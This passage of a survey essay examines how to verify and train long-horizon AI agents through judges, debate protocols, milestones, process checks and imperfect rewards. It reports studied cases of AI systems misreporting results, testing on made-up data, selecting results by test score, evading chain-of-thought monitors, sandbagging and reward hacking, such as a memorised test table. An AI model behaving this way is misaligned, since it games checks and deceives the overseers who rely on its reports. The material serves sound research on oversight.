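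| Type of problem | Judge gives one overall verdict | Judge also writes Python checks | Judge extracts facts for a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Broken user constraints | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Fabricated results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

The gain is largest for fabricated results. A judge model with seven billion parameters also detected them with over 90% accuracy when the agent was ten times its size, which is encouraging for supervising strong models with weaker ones.

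But nobody compared these verdicts with human judgements. Zhou and colleagues used a majority vote of three models as the correct answer, with each given the whole record three times. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5, the judge in the table, so a mistake it shared with another voter could count as correct. Most of the remaining errors came from the language model, which split the user's request badly or misread the record. The tasks, such as ordering food and booking travel, were also much smaller than a project of several weeks.

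### Obfuscated arguments

These methods depend on some part of the work looking wrong when its conclusion is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who had studied debates between people on physics questions, described obfuscated arguments, where this can fail. The conclusion is false but every step looks plausible, and nobody can point to the flaw, perhaps not even the person who made the argument.

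For example, a computer can quickly show that a number with several hundred digits isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and states for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of the 1,000 statements is false. To find it, an opponent would have to narrow down where the factor lies, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

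The opponent therefore knows that the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong. A reviewer would give each statement a 99.9% chance of being true. A spot check doesn't help either, because a single range contains more numbers than any computer could try.

A deliverable can mislead reviewers even if nobody intended it to. For example, a financial model may rest on 200 assumptions that all seem reasonable to an expert and still forecast profits that are impossible, judging from experience.

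This is a serious problem for the debates in which an honest model names the bad clause of a contract, since it may not know where the flaw is. In prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, it doesn't need to know. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The prover splits that claim in turn, and the debate continues this way until what remains is small enough for a person to judge.

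In the prime example, the estimator can assign 99.9% to every range. The remaining 0.1% chances add up to one expected false statement, so the prover hasn't established its conclusion. To object, the prover would have to show that a particular range is more or less likely to contain a factor, which is as hard for the prover as for everyone else.

The protocol protects an honest estimator whose computing power is comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win only if the true claim also has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its steps shift slightly. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all hold is unstable. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%.

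An honest prover therefore couldn't use the list of 1,000 ranges even for a number that is prime. It would need a different argument, and primes have short proofs that a computer can check. Nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for showing that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are sound. The theorem also applies only to models that play the debate well, and training might not produce such models.

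### Very large software tasks

Software comes closest to meeting the conditions for a valid split, and agents have completed their largest projects there. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research looked at software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. He estimated that the public models of 1 March had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected the ratio to be four. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter.

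Greenblatt says this is because agents on such tasks can write a set of tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat until their budget runs out. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it.

He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then tried this on two projects that he thought would take between three and 30 person-years. The agents did what looked to him like three to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. He didn't name the projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates. On a research task, which was to improve something already well optimised, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

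Greenblatt also cites a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* objected that the compiler was over 100,000 times slower than a real one. Tests that compare only a program's output don't measure its speed.

Another commenter argued that agents succeed at these projects partly because the projects can be split into small tasks. Suppose a company had unlimited programmers but let each one work on a project for only a few days. To reimplement an existing program, each newcomer could pick a failing test, look up how the original behaves, and fix that one thing. The commenter thought such a team could finish many of Greenblatt's projects, and that the agents' horizon might really be "a few days or a week". The team would also make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and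 leave code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly how agents fail.

Greenblatt broadly agreed. He replied that his estimates already limit agents to about what people would cost. He proposed a more precise measure, in which an agent has to match a team whose members each work for one week, with total labour of up to about 100 times the usual amount. He also thought a short horizon of this kind could have large effects, because agents are very good at picking up a project from written notes. The commenter accepted that the effects could be large, but expected them mostly in work that splits easily.

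*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for such patterns in METR's data. It used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on around 25 features, including whether experts could hand a task over after a tenth of the usual time and whether its longest sub-task takes less than 5% of the total. It then checked whether any feature explained why four models did better or worse than a task's length predicts, and found little or no support for any explanation. This is only weak evidence against the commenter, because METR avoids long tasks that people could trivially split.

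If newcomers could build a project by making one failing test pass at a time, reviewers can check it test by test too. Success on such projects therefore doesn't show that partial checks will work on projects that are harder to hand over.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the result. The original had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate it. The translation used about $165,000 of computing at list prices.

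The project met both conditions for a valid split unusually well. Each of the 1,448 files had its own standard, because the Rust version had to behave like the Zig one. Sumner also had Claude write down many of the dependencies before translating anything. One document explained how to translate each common pattern, and a table recorded how long each field of each data structure stays valid in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 instances of Claude worked in parallel. Two other instances reviewed each change without seeing the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to look for reasons the code was wrong.

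The separately translated files didn't work together at first. Sumner had also divided the code into about 100 packages to make it compile faster. Once Claude had resolved the circular dependencies between them, about 16,000 compiler errors appeared. But the compiler assigned each error to a file, which made it easy to divide up the repairs.

Bun's existing test suite checked the program's behaviour from the outside and was written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Debian Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests with nearly 1.39 million checks. Among other things, it looked for memory leaks, used up all available network connections and started about 10,000 processes. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on every platform, and says that nobody skipped or deleted any.

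Even so, 19 known regressions, features that had worked in Zig and broke in Rust, got past both the tests and the reviewers. The team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction that updated a list was inside an assertion, a line that checks that something is true. Zig runs the instruction in every version of a program, but Rust drops it from the version that users receive. In another case, Claude left in a placeholder value, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded.

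A random spot check would probably not have prevented these errors. If the 19 regressions were in 19 different files, a sample of 59 files would have had a 55% chance of including at least one. Even then, the reader would have had to flag a line that looked just like the original.

Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026 and that hardly anyone noticed the change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version in his own installation.

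The tests were so informative because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Sumner also kept the old architecture, so nobody had to judge whether the design was good. In most software projects, people have to decide these things as they go. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject many agent-written changes that pass a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

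## Intermediate milestones and checks on the working process

A milestone is an intermediate result that someone inspects before the work continues. Before Claude translated all of Bun, Sumner had it try three files. If the translation rules had contained a serious mistake, he could have found it in those files instead of in the finished program.

In a process check, a reviewer examines how the agent did the work, such as which commands it ran and which data it threw away. Suppose an agent forecasts a shop's sales by cleaning the sales records, fitting a statistical model and writing a report. If it counts returned goods as sales, the report may look normal, but a reviewer can find the error before anything depends on it by comparing the cleaned table with a few receipts. Now suppose the table is right, but the agent fits 40 models and reports only the one that best matched last year's sales.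 The table, model and report all look sound, and the reviewer needs the log of the other 39 models to see that the good match may be luck.

A developer can also use either kind of judgement as a reward during training. This doesn't improve the current forecast, but it changes how the agent tends to work on later projects. Wrongly approving a table in review spoils one report, but rewarding such tables in training teaches the agent to keep making them.

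Some research systems already have milestones. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes two systems, Carl and Zochi, that stop for human experts to verify the work before the experiments and again before and after the write-up.

### Ten stages

Suppose a project has ten stages, each building on the one before, and the agent gets each stage right 90% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

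Now add a check after every stage. The checker catches 80% of faulty stages and never rejects a sound one, and the agent redoes each rejected stage until it passes. On a given try, the stage is sound and passes with probability 0.9, or is faulty and passes with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The chance that a stage that has passed is sound is therefore

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02) = 97.8%

and the chance that all ten are sound is 0.978^10, or about 80%. The checker rejects 8% of tries, so the agent does the work of about 10.9 stages on average.

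A single check at the end, also with 80% sensitivity, does worse. If the agent has to start again whenever the finished project fails, 73% of accepted projects are sound, and the agent does 21 stages of work before a project is accepted. The reviewer also reads twice as much. Faults in early stages cause the waste, because the agent builds all the later stages on them before anyone notices.

These results depend on generous assumptions. Each of the last four rows of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

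| Arrangement | Chance that all ten stages are right | Average work, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 35% | 10 |
| One check at the end | 73% | 20.9 |
| A check after every stage | 80% | 10.9 |
| The checker also rejects 30% of sound stages | 73% | 15.4 |
| Half of all faults are invisible until later | 52% | 10.4 |
| The agent revises one approved stage in five, without a new check | 68% | 12.9 |
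| The agent repeats the same mistake on every retry | 35% | 14 |

False alarms mainly waste work. They also lower the success rate a little, since every needless retry gives the agent another chance to introduce a fault that the checker misses.

Faults that show up late take more work to fix. A database design from stage two can look fine until a feature in stage seven needs information it has no place for. The agent then has to redo stage two and probably everything after it. A reviewer can catch some of these faults earlier by using a result the way a later stage will, for example by running a few typical queries on the database, but can't foresee every use.

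Agents also revise stages that have already been approved. In the table, the agent gets each revision right 90% of the time, and nobody reviews it because of the earlier approval. Unreviewed revisions are easy to prevent in software, where version control lists every changed file and a reviewer can withdraw approval from anything that depends on those files. They are harder to prevent in a report, where changing a definition in chapter two can alter the meaning of chapter six even though the text of chapter six stays the same.

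The last row shows why unlimited retries are dangerous. An agent that has misunderstood a stage may keep submitting the same mistake. A checker who randomly misses one fault in five will eventually accept it, after five tries on average, so the checks achieve nothing. If the agent gets only two tries before a person takes over and does the stage correctly, the success rate is 69%.

Even the figure of 90% per stage may be misleading if it was measured on separate tasks. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school mathematics problems into chains, so that the answer to one problem became a number in the next. A small model with three billion parameters solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues think long chains require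 extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Larger models may lose less accuracy, but a buyer who multiplies success rates from short tasks will probably overestimate how well an agent does on a long one.

### Logs against finished papers

Luo and colleagues measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing the process. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up as a paper. They invented a new task so that the underlying models wouldn't have seen it before. In this task, a program must learn the hidden rule that sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two classes.

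In one experiment, 20% or 30% of the test examples had the wrong label, so a method that had learned the true rule would score about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs. The logs and code showed that in runs like these it had often tested its method on a fraction of the data, or on data it had made up, and it didn't mention this in some of its papers.

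Selective reporting left even less trace in the papers. Each system ran several experiments and picked one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave the systems sets of five experiments. In half of the trials, they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment 49% of the time when the scores were reversed and never when they were in their normal order. Choosing an experiment by its test score makes the result look better than it is, but the paper describes only the chosen experiment.

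Luo and colleagues then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four faults in the systems' projects. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had that fault. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Detected from the paper alone | False alarms | Detected with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
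| Test data leaking into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. If checkers with these error rates reviewed each stage of the ten-stage project, the paper-only checker would raise the success rate from 35% to just 37% and require 18 stages of work. The checker with the logs and code would raise it to 71% and require 15. This is only an illustration, since the auditor judged whole projects rather than single stages.

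A 30% false alarm rate is a serious problem where faults are rarer than in this test. If one project in ten had the fault, more than three-quarters of the projects the auditor flagged would be sound. Someone would have to look at each one, so such an auditor is more useful for choosing which projects a person should read than for rejecting projects.

The test also made the auditor's job easier in two ways. First, the auditor's instructions described the fault to look for, so the figures don't measure how well it would find a fault that nobody had thought of. Second, the logs were accurate. Leakage and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand, and for leakage they altered the logs to match. An agent that can edit its own log could leave the fault out, so a log is better evidence when separate software outside the agent's control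 writes it.

### Written reasoning as a record

Most current agents write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought is useful to check because an agent sometimes states that it is taking a shortcut, but nothing guarantees that it includes everything that influenced the agent's decision. The software that runs the agent's commands, by contrast, can log them regardless of what the agent writes.

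In 2025, researchers including several from OpenAI called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack quotes the system card as describing the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

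These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something. Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall, and OpenAI found no sign that it concealed messages inside innocent-looking text. The results show that a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than it used to be, but not that Astra's reasoning is usually misleading in ordinary work. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

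The absence of an admission in an agent's reasoning is weaker evidence than an admission, and how much weaker depends on how often an agent that cuts a corner mentions it. Suppose an agent cuts a corner in 10% of its projects. If it mentions this in 60% of those cases, a project with no admission in its reasoning still has about a 4% chance of containing a cut corner. If it mentions this in only 20% of them, the chance is about 8%, only slightly lower than the 10% chance before anyone read the reasoning. An admission is equally useful to the reviewer in both cases.

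Models could also start writing down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same network layers repeatedly and so can do more computing before writing anything. The experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people can't read any of a model's reasoning.

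A reviewer can use the agent's written reasoning to decide where to look, then confirm what matters from other records. If the agent writes that it excluded 14 patients because their data were incomplete, the reviewer can look up those patients' data. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar principle in training. Its method scores intermediate results by whether they meet the task's conditions and whether recorded evidence supports them, and it scores the final answer separately.

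### Process and outcome supervision in mathematics

Researchers first compared rewarding steps with rewarding results on mathematics problems, where a person can judge both the steps and the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and a process reward as the sum of the scores for the individual steps.

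In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school mathematics, with feedback either on the final answer alone or on each step. Feedback on the final answer alone led to about as many correct answers and needed less human labelling. To get models that also reasoned correctly, however, the researchers needed either feedback on steps or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that imitated such feedback. In their best system, 3.4% of the solutions with a correct answer contained a reasoning error, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. This difference would matter to a buyer who wants to reuse the derivation, though it might not to one who wants only the number.

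In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger advantage for judging steps over final answers on harder problems. They trained a reward model on human labels for about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions. Given 1,860 attempts at each problem, this reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. The researchers used the scores only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so their result supports process checks more directly than process rewards.

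DeepSeek tried process rewards for its R1 model but dropped them for three reasons. First, individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is right is hard, because models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Third, DeepSeek expected that using a model trained to judge steps would lead to reward hacking, and retraining the judge to prevent this would take more computing and complicate the process. DeepSeek still considered such judges useful for ranking finished answers.

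A program can label steps without people if the final answer is known. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that stops a solution after a given step, has a model complete it several times, and scores the step by the share of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. The score measures how often the model succeeds from that point, so a wrong step can still score well if the model later corrects it. More importantly, the method requires a known answer, which an open-ended research project doesn't have.

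### Milestone rewards for agents

DeepSeek's first two objections apply less to agents. An agent acts in separate steps, and after each one its environment returns something a judge can examine, such as a web page or an error message. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, developers are moving from rewarding final results towards crediting individual steps as tasks get longer.

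In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) first looked at what goes wrong without credit for milestones. They trained a small model on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating an egg. In the standard training method, GRPO, the agent attempts a task several times, and every action in an attempt gets the same credit, based on whether the attempt succeeded. An agent that finds the egg, picks it up and then puts it in the wrong place gets negative credit for all three actions. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of actions that recurred in identical situations received positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another. Between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, so they earned no reward.

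Their method, BEACON, detects milestones from changes in the game, such as the moment the agent picks up the egg. Every action that leads to a milestone earns a reward of

R × 0.95^k

where R is the reward for reaching the milestone and k is the number of steps still to go. An action ten steps before the milestone earns 60% of R. BEACON compares an attempt's actions only with those of other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a later failure doesn't count against good early work. It then adds the usual credit for the success or failure of the whole attempt.

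On ALFWorld's longest tasks, BEACON had a success rate of 92.9%, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. The researchers also tested BEACON with parts removed or damaged. The table gives average success rates, including those on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Milestones and final result (BEACON) | 91.4% | 75.6% |
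| BEACON with half the milestones missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| BEACON with milestones at random points | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Milestones only | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Milestone rewards thus worked well as a supplement to the reward for the final result, but very badly as a replacement for it in ALFWorld. With no credit for the final result, the ALFWorld agent learned actions that reached milestones but led to failure later. In WebShop, reaching the milestones nearly amounts to completing the task, so the agent's performance fell much less. The bottom row corresponds to the situation of a developer who hopes to train on partial checks because judging the whole deliverable is impractical.

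These games are also far simpler than a project of several weeks. A task counts as long if its shortest solution takes more than seven actions. The game registers whether the egg is hot, so nobody has to judge whether a milestone has been reached. BEACON also assumes that once the agent has reached a milestone, it no longer matters how it got there. This is nearly true of picking up an egg but false of producing a data set, because two tables can look identical even if the agent removed inconvenient cases from one of them. Such work still needs a process check alongside the milestone check.

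On real websites, a person or a model has to define the milestones. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write milestones for tasks such as copying a code repository, then tested how well reaching them predicted success. Only 79% of the runs that reached every milestone succeeded. Of the successful runs, 60% had reached every milestone. The other 40% took a different route, so a reviewer who required every milestone would have wrongly rejected them.

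The number of milestones reached was more informative than a strict pass or fail. If one picks a successful and a failed run at random, the successful one has the higher share of completed milestones about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore trained a second model to estimate progress P on a scale from 0 to 1, and rewarded the agent at each step for the change

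α × (P after the step − P before it)

where α sets the size of this reward. If the agent undoes its own progress, it loses what it gained, so it can't collect rewards by going in circles as long as the estimates are accurate. Success on the whole task keeps its own separate reward.

The method raised the success rate of a model with 12 billion parameters to 43.0%, compared with 35.1% for the best earlier training method on the same model. That is a difference of 13 tasks out of 165, and some of it could be chance. Milestones also helped without any training. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed its progress against a checklist as it worked, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, a gain of 15 tasks. Rewarding milestones in training and checking them during the work brought similar gains, although the comparison is rough because the models differed.

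Others have reported improvements from judging every step. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) runs a judge several times on each step and adds the average score to the reward for the final result. It cites earlier work in which this combination beat outcome rewards alone for agents that use graphical interfaces, play text games and write code. *OS-Themis* (2026) has one model propose milestones and another verify each of them, arguing that a single change on a screen is easier to judge than a whole run. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that trained judges like these can be biased or poorly calibrated, while a program that checks the final answer is usually reliable.

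### Training on shorter tasks

Milestone rewards shorten the wait between an action and its feedback. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tested whether length by itself makes training harder, using tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions a solution took. Training on the longer versions was severely unstable, because the agent rarely found a full solution by trial and error and it was hard to tell which actions had mattered. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) adds that the random variation in the credit an action receives can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

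Kim and colleagues stabilised training by letting the agent combine several actions into one or by dividing the goal into subgoals. Agents trained on shortened tasks could often solve longer ones without more training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a model that trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and could solve some with 45. According to the same summary, the agents struggled with puzzles that required a new solving technique, so the training increased the length of the tasks they could handle more than it expanded their skills.

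Shorter attempts aren't always better, because the best length depends on the task and on how good the agent already is. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that letting agents take more steps per attempt during training helped on AppWorld, where tasks involve several apps, but hurt on BFCL, a test of using software tools.

Motwani and colleagues don't use milestone rewards. They train first on single school problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, and reward only the final answer. In one chain, the first problem is to find how much a babysitter earned in 50 minutes. That answer sets the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the amount still needed to buy the wallet becomes the length of a letter in the third. A program can produce any number of such chains, and nobody has to judge the steps.

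Training on short chains before long ones matters because a model learns by comparing successes with failures. Before training, the model solved 3.6% of chains of five, so with eight attempts at each, about three-quarters of the chains would yield no success to compare with the failures. It solved 35% of chains of two, so 97% of those would yield at least one success in eight attempts. By the time training reaches the long chains, the model is good enough to solve some of them.

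After the full course, the success rate was 9.8% on chains of five and had risen from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four. Training only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths did not improve performance on the longer chains. Motwani and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, lengthening the chains gradually requires exponentially fewer examples than starting with the longest ones, and gives a training signal comparable to rewarding every step.

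Accuracy on harder mathematics competitions and similar tests rose by a factor of up to 2.06, although the model had trained only on school problems. This is some evidence that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, but these tests also have known answers. The method needs short problems with known answers to build its chains, and nobody has shown that a project such as choosing a research direction can be assembled from such problems.

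## Training a model against partial checks

Individual spot checks can be less reliable in training than when they are used to accept a deliverable, because the developer combines thousands of scores and needs them to be right only on average. But the agent changes in response to the scores, and the faults that remain after training may be the ones the checker misses.

### Spot checks as a reward

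Suppose a checker reads 25 random parts of a deliverable, and the agent's reward is the share of them that are sound. The expected reward equals the share of sound parts in the whole deliverable, so it is an unbiased estimate of average quality. If 80% of the parts are sound, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08

or 8 percentage points. A single score can easily mislead. If one attempt has 80% sound parts and another has 70%, the better one gets the higher score about 75% of the time, the lower score 16% of the time, and the same score otherwise. Over 100 attempts of each kind, however, the standard error of the difference in average scores falls to about 1.2 points, so the ten-point advantage is clear.

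As with the judge that graded 200 criteria, a checker's random mistakes weaken this signal but don't usually reverse it. If the checker misses 30% of faulty parts and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, the ten-point advantage is multiplied by 0.65 (one minus the sum of the two error rates) and shrinks to 6.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a theoretical analysis in which the same factor determines how fast the model learns. If the factor is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse.

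Experiments broadly support this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a small model on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In one version, they inverted the results of all attempts at a problem together. When they did this 20% of the time, the final score was within one percentage point of the score after training on uncorrupted results, though the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly three points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

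Inverting the results of individual attempts did more damage. Inverting only 10% of them lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, although this comparison is based on few runs. Spot checks on open-ended work resemble this second case, because each attempt gets its own sample. Two research reports on the same question contain different claims, so a checker can't read the same 25 parts of both. A developer can compensate with larger samples or more attempts.

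Plesner and colleagues drew new checker errors each time the model was given a problem, so the model could not learn the kind of lasting blind spot that real checkers have.

### When average quality is enough

An agent trained on average quality will still make some errors. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when this is acceptable. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

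In the formal version, the system makes T decisions. The number ρ is the most that any one decision can change the expected value of the outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The number k is how many decisions pass before the developer can retrain on the result of one. The goal is to come within about

ρk√T

of the total value that a system doing what people want would achieve, ignoring constant factors. The average shortfall per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the number of decisions grows.

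For example, suppose an agent answers a million customer complaints, a bad answer costs at most $10, and retraining lags 100 answers behind. The bound is about $1 million, or $1 per complaint. If a single answer could cost $10 million, the bound would be a trillion dollars, which is too high to be useful. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for a simple class of learning problems that doesn't include neural networks. Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

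Replies to customers, translated product descriptions and labels for a photo archive usually meet the condition. A contract that one clause can void doesn't, and neither does a trading program that one wrong sign can ruin. A research project may fail it because the first choice of data set determines most of the later work. Slow feedback is also a problem because it makes k very large. A plan for drug research, for example, may take years to prove wrong.

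Errors in practice attempts do little harm, even when the agent is training for high-stakes work, because the developer discards the attempts. But the agent still has to learn to avoid fatal errors, and it learns this very slowly from a score for average quality. One wrong sign among 400 functions lowers the expected score by 0.25 percentage points, while the sampling noise is 8 points. The difference in average scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 8,000 attempts with the error and 8,000 without it. The agent would learn faster if critical parts counted for more of the score, but someone would have to know which parts were critical.

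Christiano chose the low-stakes case because it is simpler than the full problem, and doesn't claim that it is safe. A situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Random sampling would show them some of these steps, but they would still have to recognise that something was wrong.

### How training makes errors systematic

Suppose 10% of the parts of an agent's reports contain a wrong date, which the checker always catches, and another 10% misread a statistical test, which the checker never catches. The average score is 90%, and the true quality is 80%. Training might remove only the wrong dates, raising the score to 100% and the quality to 90%. But the agent might also learn to spend its limited time on dates and rush the statistics. If misread tests rise to 25% of parts, the score still reaches 100% while the quality falls to 75%.

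In both cases, checker sensitivity falls from 50% to zero, although the checker hasn't changed. Sensitivity measured before training may therefore be much higher than sensitivity afterwards. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. With 59 checks and an error rate of 5%, that drop would raise the chance of missing every error from 13% to 60%. The 68% and 17% rates come from comparing different models, not from following one model through training.

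They also describe a controlled experiment in which the checker accepted any answer containing a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", 0.6% of the trained model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much the trigger increased the reward and how often the model used it before training. An error that rarely appears in an audit can therefore become the main thing a model learns.

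In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) similarly planted known biases in an AI judge, which let them identify when the reward began to diverge from quality. Judges also have biases of their own. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge model scored each answer against a rubric, and a panel of three stronger models checked the judge's verdicts without influencing the training.

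At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria that the judge had started marking as met. With a weak judge, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. The judges mostly made ordinary reading mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements or was merely on the right topic. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

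A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, a panel of model judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% was on avoiding errors or other undesirable content. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Because the judges were models, they may have missed some problems too.

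Software tests have the same weakness when each one covers a single feature. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an entire operating system. For a database, the visible tests checked selecting, joining and grouping records separately, and the hidden tests combined them. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but their code often failed the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler.

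These agents revised their code until it passed the tests but weren't trained on them, so optimising even a single deliverable against local checks can create a gap. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, although an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would also produce a gap. Code size also explained only about a fifth of the variation.

### Four verifiers for coding agents

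*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. The team tried four kinds of verifier, each for a different type of coding work.

A test suite verified repairs to existing software. Agents sometimes found the published fix instead of working one out. They retrieved published fixes in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. The tests check only the final code, so the team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and lowers the reward for known shortcuts. Between rounds of training, a reviewing agent searched recent attempts for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list.

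The team then compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

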